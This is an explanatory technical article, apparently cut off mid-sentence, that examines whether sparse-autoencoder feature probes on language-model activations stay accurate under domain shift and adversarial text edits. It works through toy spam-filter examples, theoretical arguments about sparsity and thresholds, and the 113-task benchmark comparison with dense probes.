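# Do sparse autoencoder features remain useful for classification under adversarial inputs and domain shift?

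## What a sparse-autoencoder classifier is, and what can change around it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts the internal state of a larger one into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers use SAEs mainly to interpret language models. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text as a vector of a few thousand numbers, called activations. Each activation tends to help represent many unrelated concepts. An SAE converts the vector into a much longer list, called a code, and researchers hope that each entry will match a single concept a person could name, such as offers of money or text in French. Each entry is called a feature (or a "latent" in many papers), and it fires on an input when its value is above zero.

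An SAE probe is a simple classifier trained on these features to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. The older, simpler alternative is the dense probe, a classifier, usually logistic regression, trained directly on the raw activations. Either probe may later be applied to texts that differ from its training set because they come from another source, group, language or year, or because someone has edited them to make the probe misclassify them.

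### From activations to features

Write h for the activation vector of one token and z for its code. In the notation of Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and the decoder are:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. Multiplying that row by h and adding the feature's bias gives the feature's pre-activation, a measure of how far h points in that feature's direction. The function φ then turns the pre-activations into feature values, most of which are zero. The decoder has one fixed direction per feature. It scales each direction by the feature's value and adds them up to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the remainder h − ĥ the SAE error.

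Training needs no labels. It minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, usually plus a penalty that grows as more features fire. The average number of features that fire at once is called the SAE's L0.

The main types of SAE differ in φ. Suppose an SAE has four features, and their pre-activations on some token are 2.0, 0.3, −0.5 and 1.1.

ReLU, the original choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, so the code is (2.0, 0.3, 0, 1.1). The 0.3 may be noise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain that when a concept is absent, its pre-activation is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also shrinks the values of features that fire correctly. The usual L1 penalty on the sum of the feature values shrinks those values too.

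TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the code becomes (2.0, 0, 0, 1.1). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it sets L0 directly and makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged and anything below becomes zero. With every threshold at 0.5, the code is again (2.0, 0, 0, 1.1).

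TopK and JumpReLU can respond differently when the input changes. Suppose a rewording raises the second pre-activation from 0.3 to 1.8 and leaves the others unchanged. Under TopK the code becomes (2.0, 1.8, 0, 0), so the fourth feature drops out even though its own pre-activation has not changed. Under JumpReLU the fourth feature stays, and the code is (2.0, 1.8, 0, 1.1). Because a feature's value under TopK depends on the other pre-activations, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes replacing TopK with JumpReLU after training, before building classifiers on the features. JumpReLU is also brittle near its threshold, because a pre-activation that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 takes the feature's value from 0.51 to zero. The newer variants listed in *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026), including Gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka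 SAEs, impose sparsity in other ways but use the same encoder–decoder scheme.

An SAE probe therefore depends on both the large unlabelled text collection used to train the SAE, often general web text, and the much smaller labelled set used to train the probe for its task. New inputs can differ greatly from either.

### Building the classifier

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a benchmark of 113 classification tasks, set out a recipe that is easy to follow. Run each training text through the language model and take the activations of the last token at one layer. Encode them with the SAE. For every feature, compute its mean over each of the two classes and take the absolute difference:

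difference for feature i = | mean of z_i over class 1 − mean of z_i over class 0 |

The classifier is a logistic regression fitted only on the k features with the largest differences. (This k is unrelated to the k in TopK.) Kantamneni and colleagues mostly set k to 16 or 128, from SAEs with 16,000 to a million features, on the hypothesis that a few features represent the concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a general test suite for SAEs, uses as few as one feature.

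Logistic regression multiplies each chosen feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The L1 penalty here applies to the classifier's weights. It grows with their absolute size and pushes those that help little to exactly zero.

An example spam filter has six training messages and an SAE with four features. Each feature has the name a person might give it after reading the texts on which it fires.

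| Message | A: offer of money | B: greeting by name | C: English prose | D: exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Spam 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spam 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimate 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Legitimate 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean over spam | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean over legitimate | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

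With k = 2 the filter keeps A and B. Feature C fires often and strongly but equally in both classes, so it is worthless here. A logistic regression with a moderate L1 penalty then gives, after rounding:

score = 0.4 × A − 1.1 × B + 0.5

A positive score means spam. The three spam messages score 2.5, 2.1 and 0.5, and the legitimate ones score −1.7, −0.6 and −2.8. The third spam message doesn't offer money, and the filter catches it only because it doesn't address the recipient by name.

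Instead of using only the last token, a builder can encode every token and take each feature's maximum (max-pooling) or average (mean-pooling) over the text. The choice matters when people tamper with the text. In models that process text from left to right, appended words don't change the activations of earlier tokens, so they can raise a maximum but never lower it. They can dilute an average, though, and they replace the last token.

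A dense probe uses h directly, without the encoding and selection steps. Kantamneni and colleagues fit theirs to all the entries of h with an L2 penalty on the weights, which grows with their squares and so keeps them small without setting them to zero.

Researchers often compare classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In the toy example every spam message outscores every legitimate one, so the AUC is 1. Adding a legitimate letter from a bank, with A at 3 and B at 1, lowers the AUC to about 0.92. The letter scores 0.6, above the third spam message, so only eleven of the twelve pairs of one spam and one legitimate message are in the right order.

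AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, which makes it suitable for comparing methods but can hide a practical failure. If all scores rise by 3 on new mail, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a filter with its cut-off at zero marks all the toy messages as spam.

### How the inputs can change

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Studies of SAE probes repeatedly use three kinds of OOD data.

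Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but the rule that links input to label, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them. For the spam filter, *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes emails that become much longer and arrive from another time zone, while what makes an email spam stays the same.

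Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups in the data but not the groups themselves. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes the training data as a weighted mixture of groups, Σ α_i p_i(x, y), and the test data as the same mixture with new weights β_i. A filter trained mostly on mail from office workers, with a little from students, faces this shift when a university installs it. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) judge a classifier in this setting by its error on the worst group, because a good average can hide bad results on a small one. If the training mail had included none from students, Koh and colleagues would call the problem domain generalisation, though they concede that a group with very few training examples falls somewhere between the two.

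Temporal shift means that the test data come from a later date than the training data. The term doesn't specify what has changed, and several things may change at once. In spam filtering, for example, the proportion of spam can vary. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, combined one archive of spam from 2002 with his own saved mail and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. Topics also come and go. The words "nigeria" and "assistance" predicted little before the "Nigerian money" scam, then surged with it. This changed both the inputs and the link between certain words and the label, which a pure covariate shift would leave intact.

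None of these shifts requires anyone to be working against the classifier. Fawcett's spammers were, and they wrote "v.ia.g.ra", broke up words with invisible code, and padded messages with ordinary vocabulary. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the output of a model or classifier. An adversarial setting specifies what the adversary may change and what they know. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

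Li and colleagues let the adversary change only the text. They argue that this is the realistic threat, since tampering with a raw input is far easier than reaching into a model's activations. They measure the change by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. For an original text x with code z, the untargeted adversary looks for a text x′ with code z′ that solves:

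maximise the distance between z and z′, subject to edit distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

A targeted adversary wants x′ to produce a code close to that of some chosen, unrelated text. In both cases the goal is to change the SAE code. An adversary who wants to fool an SAE probe instead tries to change its score, which depends on only k of the features. An edit could alter hundreds of other features without affecting the classification, or flip it by moving a single feature the probe uses.

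The two usual extremes of attacker knowledge are white-box and black-box. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has only limited access. For an SAE classifier, full knowledge would mean having the weights of the language model, the SAE and the probe, which lets the attacker compute which token to swap. An attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones get through has to search by trial and error.

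### Where a classifier can fail

Between the text and the verdict there are three steps, and something can go wrong at each.

The model's activations may change. If a spammer breaks "money back guarantee" into fragments, the language model may produce an h that contains little information about an offer. No classifier that reads only h can recover the missing information, so the dense probe and the SAE probe both do worse.

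The SAE may also encode h badly even when h still carries the information. For example, a spam message with A at 5 and B at 1 scores 1.4 on the toy filter. If the pre-activation of A falls below its threshold, or stronger features displace A from a TopK code, then A becomes zero, the score drops to −0.6 and the filter lets the message through. A dense probe might still have caught it.

In the last case, the features fire as intended but the classifier relies on the wrong ones. Suppose spammers learn their victims' names and use them in greetings. A message with A at 4 and B at 3 then scores −1.2. Feature B correctly detects the greeting, but the link between greetings and legitimate mail held only in the training data, so it is a spurious correlation. A dense probe can learn the same link, so this failure is not specific to SAEs.

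Retraining probes on newly labeled examples of the changed texts helps to tell these cases apart. If a retrained dense probe does well, the information is still in h. If a retrained probe on the SAE features also does well, the features still carry the information, and the fault lay with the old selection or the old weights. The second and third cases are not always easy to separate. If a feature fires on a concept in only one kind of text, one could blame the SAE for covering only part of the concept or the classifier for relying on that part. Kantamneni and colleagues face the same choice when they ask whether a failing probe uses spurious features or sound features that do not generalize to the new data.

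An SAE probe can be useful in an absolute sense, if it still classifies well on the changed inputs, or in a relative sense, if it does better on them than a dense probe. Suppose an SAE probe falls from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.85 on new mail while the dense probe falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The SAE probe is noticeably worse than before but now better than the dense probe. If the dense probe had instead fallen from 0.99 to 0.88, it would have lost slightly more than the SAE probe but still scored higher, so a smaller drop alone does not make the SAE worth adding. A failure in the model's own activations lowers absolute usefulness but may not change the comparison, whereas a failure in the SAE's encoding harms only the SAE probe.

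## Theoretical arguments for and against robustness

The usual argument that SAE probes should withstand a change of inputs is that they use few features. The change can affect a 16-feature probe only through those 16 features. A dense probe weights every entry of the activation vector, so it can fit any quirk of the training data that the vector encodes.

However, choosing the 16 features can pick out some that match the labels only by chance. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the label and fires on a random half of all texts. With 20 labelled texts, the chance that it fires on exactly the positive ones is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. An SAE with a million such features would contain, on average, one that matches the labels perfectly. With 40 texts, the expected number drops to about one millionth. Searching over more features therefore requires more training data, but the amount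 grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

### The sparsity theorem

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this reasoning to OOD data. They start from philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about the invented word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". Aaronson and colleagues prefer "emeralds are green" because it predicts the color from the kind of stone alone, while "emeralds are grue" also needs the date.

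In the theorem, each input has n features and the true rule f depends on at most k of them. A learner picks a rule g that also reads at most k features and gets every training example right. Let S be the set of features that f or g reads, so S has at most 2k members. Suppose the number m of training examples satisfies

m ≥ C · (d + k log n) / ε · log(1 / (δε))

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the rules on k features, meaning the size of the largest set of inputs that such rules can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such g errs on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, provided that the features in S have the same joint distribution in the test data as in the training data. The other features can change in any way at all, even to values that never occurred in training.

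The proof starts from the fact that f and g depend only on the features in S. Those features therefore determine whether the two rules disagree on an input. If they have the same joint distribution in both datasets, the rules disagree equally often in both. A 1989 result bounds how often the rules disagree on data like the training data.

The condition must cover the features g uses as well as those that determine the true label. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a true rule f = x₁ and a second feature x₂ that is 0 throughout training. The rule "x₁ or x₂ but not both" fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout the test data, that rule is always wrong, even if the distribution of x₁ is the same as in training.

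Distributions are rarely identical, so a second version of the theorem requires only overlap. Any event that involves the features in S and has a probability of at least ε in the test data must be at least r times as probable in training. With r = 0.1, a combination of features that appears in 20% of the new mail must have appeared in at least 2% of the old. This version requires roughly 1/r times as many training examples. If the combination never occurred in training, r is 0 and the guarantee no longer holds.

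### Whether SAE features meet the conditions

Aaronson and colleagues don't discuss SAEs, but one can treat the entries of an SAE code as the n features, because the SAE assigns them without using the labels. The difficulty lies in the theorem's two assumptions about the world.

The theorem requires the true rule to depend on only a few SAE features. If the SAE spreads "offer of money" over 50 features, or has no feature for it, then no rule that uses only a few features is right on both the old and the new mail. The version of the theorem for imperfect rules limits the test error to (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the family achieves and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error. With opt at 0.05, λ at 0.12 and r at 0.5, it only guarantees a test error of at most 34% plus ε.

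The features in S must also overlap between the training and test distributions, and the spam filter from the previous section doesn't meet this condition. Once spammers greet their victims by name, offers of money (A) and personal greetings (B) often occur together, which they never did in the training mail. Sparsity can't prevent this. A filter that read only B would be as sparse as possible and fit the six training messages perfectly, but it would let through every spam message that greets its victim by name.

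Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, measure something close to this overlap on real SAE features. Their theorem bounds a language model's own prediction error on text of the same kind as their sample, so it does not cover classifiers under shift. The bound includes a penalty for inputs that activate features outside a pool collected from 6,250 short sequences. For Gemma-2B, the penalty was 0.12 bits on ordinary English and 1.67 bits on random tokens. For the smaller GPT-2, it was 0.23 and 1.93 bits. The features of new English text therefore nearly always fell within the pool. But the pool held 15,985 of the SAE's 16,384 features, so this result is weak evidence about whether the 16 features in a particular probe keep their joint distribution. Random tokens are also a far more extreme change than a new source of mail.

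The theorem doesn't clearly favour SAE probes over dense ones either. Aaronson and colleagues prove a parallel version for rules that depend on a few directions of the input instead of a few coordinates, and a dense probe uses a single direction. If the true rule also depends on a single direction in the activations, the two datasets only have to agree on those two directions. Sparsity might reduce the number of training examples needed, though. For activations with 512 entries, dense linear probes have a VC dimension of 513. For linear probes on 16 out of 2,048 SAE features, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 1,290, and for probes on a single feature about 84. The true value for 16 features may be well below 1,290, but the theory shows a clear reduction only if very few SAE features are enough.

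Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with American census data. They trained logistic regressions on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. They varied the L1 penalty so that the models used between 8 and about 700 columns. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 101 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians was 87.5% and 87.6% at the same two points, so the Californian data would not have revealed the problem.

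The paper describes this only as an association. It compares the distribution of each column separately, whereas the theorem requires the joint distribution. Its results also suggest that the number of columns is not the only factor. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% with about 672 columns to 77.3% with about 702. The 30 extra columns seem unlikely to explain that drop, and the model with more columns also had a weaker penalty, which allowed larger weights. Dense probes are normally trained with an L2 penalty, but the experiment has no such baseline. The census columns are also quantities that people defined in advance, such as age or hours worked, whereas an SAE has to learn its features.

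### Information that the code leaves out

An SAE computes its code from the activations, so the code can't contain more information about the input than the activations do, and it can easily contain less. Training penalizes the SAE's squared reconstruction error, so dropping a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations barely increases the loss. If the label depends on that direction, the SAE probe loses that signal, while the dense probe still has it.

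The decoder formula shows exactly where the loss occurs. Let w be the weights of a dense probe and d_i the decoder direction of feature i. Because h equals the reconstruction ĥ plus the SAE error, the dense probe's score (leaving out its own constant) is

w·h = w·b_dec + Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·(h − ĥ)

A linear probe on all the features can reproduce the constant and the sum by giving feature i the weight w·d_i, but it has no access to the last term, the reconstruction error. A probe on 16 features also loses the rest of the sum, except where its chosen features can substitute for the others. The reconstruction error can grow on unfamiliar text because the SAE learned to reconstruct its training text. The controlled comparisons in the next section address how much accuracy probes lose in practice.

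The best possible classifier on h is at least as good as the best possible classifier on z, but a dense probe is only the best *linear* classifier on h. Because the encoder's threshold is non-linear, a linear probe on the code can separate classes that no linear probe on the activations can. For example, if a concept counts only when its strength passes a certain level, the SAE may have removed the noise below that level. The encoder certainly loses information, but whether that loss outweighs this advantage depends on the task.

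### New combinations of familiar concepts

Robust SAE features should handle new combinations of familiar concepts. If one feature represents "offer of money" and another represents "French", a text with both should activate both features, even if no training text combined them. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that neither dense probes nor SAEs handle such combinations reliably.

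One analysis assumes that the activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, h = Σ c_j u_j, where c_j is the strength of concept j and only a few strengths are above zero on any input. There are more concepts than dimensions (superposition), so the directions have to overlap. The test data consist of combinations of concepts that were left out of the training data. In the simplest case, concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training and so do 2 and 3, while the test inputs pair 1 with 3. The label is whether c₁ exceeds 0.5. This rule is the same in training and test, and every concept appears in training, so this looks like a mild covariate shift.

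A small worked example shows why a dense probe fails. Place three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A probe can compute the score s = h₁ + 0.58 h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of h, and answer yes when s exceeds 0.5. The score equals c₁ on inputs with concepts 1 and 2, and −c₃, which is never positive, on inputs with concepts 2 and 3, so the probe classifies all the training data correctly. On the new pair, concepts 1 and 3, the score is c₁ − c₃. If c₁ is 0.9 and c₃ is 0.6, the score is 0.3 and the probe wrongly answers no.

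We can still recover from h which two concepts are present and their strengths, because the three pairs of directions divide the plane into three wedges that don't overlap. For example, c₁ is h₁ + 0.58 |h₂|, or zero if that is negative. An SAE feature can't compute this because its encoder takes one weighted sum and then applies a cutoff, which can't produce the absolute value of h₂.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves the general form of this limit, which is that an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple non-linearity can't recover every sparse code when there are more concepts than dimensions. This is a worst-case result, and the paper notes that such an encoder may still do well on typical data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that encoders with more layers recover the codes better.

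Barin-Pacela and colleagues base their positive case on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the matrix of concept directions roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries, two different codes with k active concepts each can't produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and so can't map to zero. Random directions preserve lengths in this way with high probability once the number of dimensions is around k log(n/k), where n is now the number of concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, that is about 920 dimensions, compared with about 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has about 4,000, which is enough for compressed sensing but not for linear recovery, although both estimates ignore constant factors.

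Their remedy is to stop relying on a fixed encoder and to solve a small optimisation problem for each input: find the code c that minimises

½ ‖h − Uc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

where the columns of U, called the dictionary, are the concept directions. (This λ is the weight on the sparsity penalty.) An algorithm called FISTA does this by repeatedly adjusting all the entries of c to reduce the error and then shrinking them towards zero. Because it starts afresh on every input, it has no habits from the training combinations to fall back on.

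The evidence for SAEs is experimental. On artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on held-out combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. With a learned dictionary, FISTA beat the linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts but fell behind with more. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations for any number of concepts, and more training data didn't close the gap in a test with 100 concepts.

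Experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that this comes from the SAE's dictionary, although their introduction attributes it to the "brittle, amortised encoder". When they kept the dictionary and replaced only the encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved. The SAE's decoder directions were substantially wrong, and no inference method can make up for that. The open problem is therefore how to learn good dictionaries at scale, which their own method also fails to do with 5,000 concepts.

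The remedy, per-input coding with a learned dictionary, has had only modest testing on real language models. With Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8% over eight text-classification datasets, against 95.6% for a probe on raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. With the smaller Pythia-70M, the figures were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. All these tests were in-distribution, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. The evidence for the compositional failure therefore comes from artificial data with exactly linear mixing and test inputs that contain only unseen combinations. The failure weakens the claim that SAE features are a sounder basis for generalisation, but it also affects dense probes, so it doesn't predict that SAE probes will do worse than dense ones.

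### Features close to their threshold

Small changes to the activations are a different threat because, as the previous section noted, they can switch a JumpReLU feature on or off when it is near its threshold. A probe that relies on such a feature is therefore also brittle.

A small change in activations can reverse a sparse probe's answer by switching off a feature. For example, a feature might have a unit-length encoder direction, a pre-activation of 2.10 and a threshold of 2.00. If the probe gives it a weight of 1 and the rest of the classifier contributes −1.00, the score is 1.10 and the answer is yes. Moving the activation vector by 0.11 against the encoder direction lowers the pre-activation to 1.99, which switches the feature off and drops the score to −1.00. The score changes by 2.10, about nineteen times the size of the move. The score of a dense probe with a unit-length weight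 vector would change by at most 0.11, and reversing its answer from the same starting score would take a move ten times as large.

The jump in the activation function causes this, not sparsity itself. With a plain ReLU, the same feature would have fallen from 2.10 to 1.99 and the score to 0.99. TopK also jumps whenever one feature displaces another.

The jump also makes formal guarantees harder to obtain. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes provable limits on how far an SAE's output can differ from that of the model component it replaces. The limits were looser for the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, than for a smooth counterpart on GPT-2 of similar size, and the paper attributes this to the jump. It also finds that thresholds in Gemma 2 2B tend to rise with depth. The jump is as large as the threshold, so switching off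 a feature in a late layer tends to cause a larger drop in its activation, though activations may also grow with depth.

A threshold can also protect a probe against small perturbations. A feature with a pre-activation of 1.50 and a threshold of 2.00 stays at zero if its pre-activation changes by less than 0.50, while a dense probe responds to every movement along its direction. Whether thresholds hurt or help overall depends on how many of the probe's features have pre-activations near their thresholds on real inputs, which theory can't settle. A later section covers experiments with edited text that measure how often features switch on or off.

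### The guarantee for sparse PCA

For some sparse representations, one can prove that no small perturbation of the input will change a classifier's answer. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, study principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses an input x into a shorter vector Wx whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of x. In sparse PCA most of the weights in W are zero, so each sum uses only a few entries of x. A linear classifier applied to Wx, with weights u and bias b, has the score u·Wx + b, so its weights on the original input are Wᵀu.

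Let the margin be the distance of the score from zero on the correct side. A perturbation e changes the score by (Wᵀu)·e. If no entry of e exceeds t in size, the change is at most t times the sum of the absolute combined weights. If instead the length of e is at most t, the change is at most t times the length of the combined weight vector. In both cases the multiplier is called the dual norm, and the answer can't change as long as

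t < margin / dual norm of Wᵀu

If an adversary may change every pixel by up to t, the certified radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute combined weights. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and there are four pixels. With combined weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is 2, so the adversary cannot change the classification when t is below 0.2. With combined weights of (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum is 1 and the radius doubles to 0.4. If the perturbation is instead measured by its Euclidean length, the radius is 0.4 for both weight vectors, because both have length 1.

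Steunou and colleagues say that sparsity helps in both settings, but their argument for the second is weaker. It relies on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Under their definitions, that factor is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for sparse PCA, so it gives sparse PCA no advantage.

Their experiments fit this pattern. They projected images onto 100 to 200 components, kept about 5% of the weights in each sparse component for the digit data, and trained a small neural network on the projections. On handwritten digits, under a one-step white-box attack that altered each pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better on greyscale photographs of airplanes and frogs. The gap was smaller when the limit applied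 to the overall length of the perturbation, and slight against a black-box attack. Because the classifier was non-linear, these results don't test the certificate. They show only that the predicted benefit of sparse weights also appears in a setting that the exact theorem doesn't cover.

The sparse PCA certificate doesn't carry over to SAE probes. Sparse PCA has few non-zero *weights*, so an adversary gains nothing by altering a pixel that no component uses. An SAE has few non-zero *feature values*, but each encoder row normally uses every entry of the activation vector, and nothing in SAE training makes the dual norm small. The threshold also invalidates the proof's first step, because the change in the score is no longer (Wᵀu)·e. The proof does apply to the dense probe, whose score is linear in h. Its certified radius is the margin divided by the length of its weight vector, or 1.10 in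 the threshold example.

A JumpReLU probe is linear as long as none of its features crosses a threshold, so it has a certificate, though a weaker one. The safe radius is at least the smaller of two numbers: the distance to the nearest threshold among the features the probe uses, and the margin divided by the length of the combined weights of the active features. In the example these are 0.10 and 1.10, so the certified radius is 0.10. For TopK, the calculation has to include all the SAE's features, because any of them can displace one the probe uses.

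*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves a similar result for classifiers on codes that come from an optimisation problem like the one FISTA solves. Its certificate requires an "encoder gap", which measures how far the pattern of zeros in the code is from changing. The certified radius is at most half the sparsity penalty λ. Raising λ therefore allows a larger radius, but it also makes the code cruder, which can reduce accuracy.

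For a language model, a radius of this kind limits changes to the activations, but an adversary normally edits the text. Replacing one word might move h by far more than 1.10 or far less than 0.10, so the certificate is useful only to someone who knows how far such edits move h.

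## Controlled comparisons on new prompts and datasets

Three 2025 studies trained SAE probes and dense probes on the same texts, then tested both on texts from other sources. Dense probes did better in two of the studies, and the third found mixed results for both kinds of probe.

### The benchmark of 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose SAE probes the first section described, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as deciding whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard even for people, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and the average test set has 1,945 examples.

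Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the dense methods worked best on its activations. They also found that probes worked better on SAEs with a higher L0, while the number of features in the SAE hardly mattered.

Training probes on many SAEs and reporting the best test score can make SAEs look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improves results, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows". The ordinary methods are logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all trained on raw activations. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data, which are labelled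 examples kept out of training, and recorded its AUC on the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes in the set and compared the two test scores.

For example, a logistic regression might have a validation AUC of 0.93 and a test AUC of 0.92, while an SAE probe has 0.94 and 0.90. A researcher choosing between them based on validation AUC would pick the SAE probe, which lowers the test AUC by 0.02 compared with using the logistic regression.

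With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since a dense probe with enough data doesn't need the SAE. They expected SAE probes to do better when the training data were poor, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from none to half. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. The results for small training sets therefore don't support the idea, discussed in the previous section, that sparse probes need fewer examples, at least for probes with 16 or 128 features.

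The quiver test is slightly unfair to SAE probes, because each extra candidate is another chance for a probe to do well on the validation data by luck. The paper acknowledges this, but the best ordinary method also did better than the best SAE probe in a direct comparison. Adding SAE probes again brought no improvement on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK SAEs.

### Why shifted data needed a different test

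The quiver test assumes that validation data resemble test data, which is false under covariate shift. Suppose probe P has an AUC of 0.98 on validation data from the old source and 0.70 on the new source, while probe Q has 0.97 and 0.85. The procedure picks P because it did slightly better on the old data, so the procedure's score on the new data is weak evidence about which kind of probe is more robust. Validation data from the new source would fix this, but anyone who had them could also train on them.

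Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a single logistic regression on raw activations with a single SAE probe. They made the same comparison for flipped labels, because the validation labels were flipped too.

They trained both probes on the ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples from each of eight shifted datasets:

- Two came from GLUE-X, a collection of out-of-distribution versions of standard language tests. One tests whether a sentence is grammatical and the other tests logical entailment.
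- Three were phrase-detection tasks ("living room", "social security" and "control group") in which the researchers changed the language of the text.
- Three were about historical figures: whether the person is male, American or a politician. The researchers altered the form of the names or used cartoon characters instead.

The dense probe generally did better than the SAE probe on the shifted data. For example, the best SAE feature for the "living room" task had an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary test data but 0.64 on the shifted data, because it fires on the English phrase and not on the French one. Dropping features that looked irrelevant to the task recovered only a little of the lost performance.

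This evidence is weaker than the size of the benchmark suggests. There are only eight shifted datasets, and with 300 examples each, the result on each is noisy. At an AUC of 0.80 with balanced classes, the standard error is about 0.026, so a gap of 0.03 on one dataset could easily be chance, though testing both probes on the same texts reduces the noise in the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues also skipped the shift test on Llama because of the extra work, so the result comes from one model.

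The choice of SAE may also have put the SAE probe at a disadvantage. For the shift test, Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with 131,000 features and an L0 of 114 because Neuronpedia, a public website, had descriptions of its features. Elsewhere they used the SAEs with the highest L0, which had produced the best probes. An SAE with a higher L0 might have narrowed the gap, but it might also have lost more performance under the shift.

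### Reading every token

All of these probes read only the last token. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all tokens, on a single dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this advantage came from a weak dense baseline, because the baseline also used the maximum of each entry of the raw activations.

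Taking the maximum of each entry across tokens works badly for raw activations because individual entries of an activation vector usually have no meaning of their own. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), and the concept of interest points in the direction (1, −1). The tokens score 4 and −6 in that direction, so the first token clearly contains the concept. Taking the maximum of each entry gives (3, 4), which scores −1, so the pooled vector no longer shows that the concept was present. SAE features have less of this problem because each one is supposed to represent a concept by itself.

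Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, an attention-pooled probe. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

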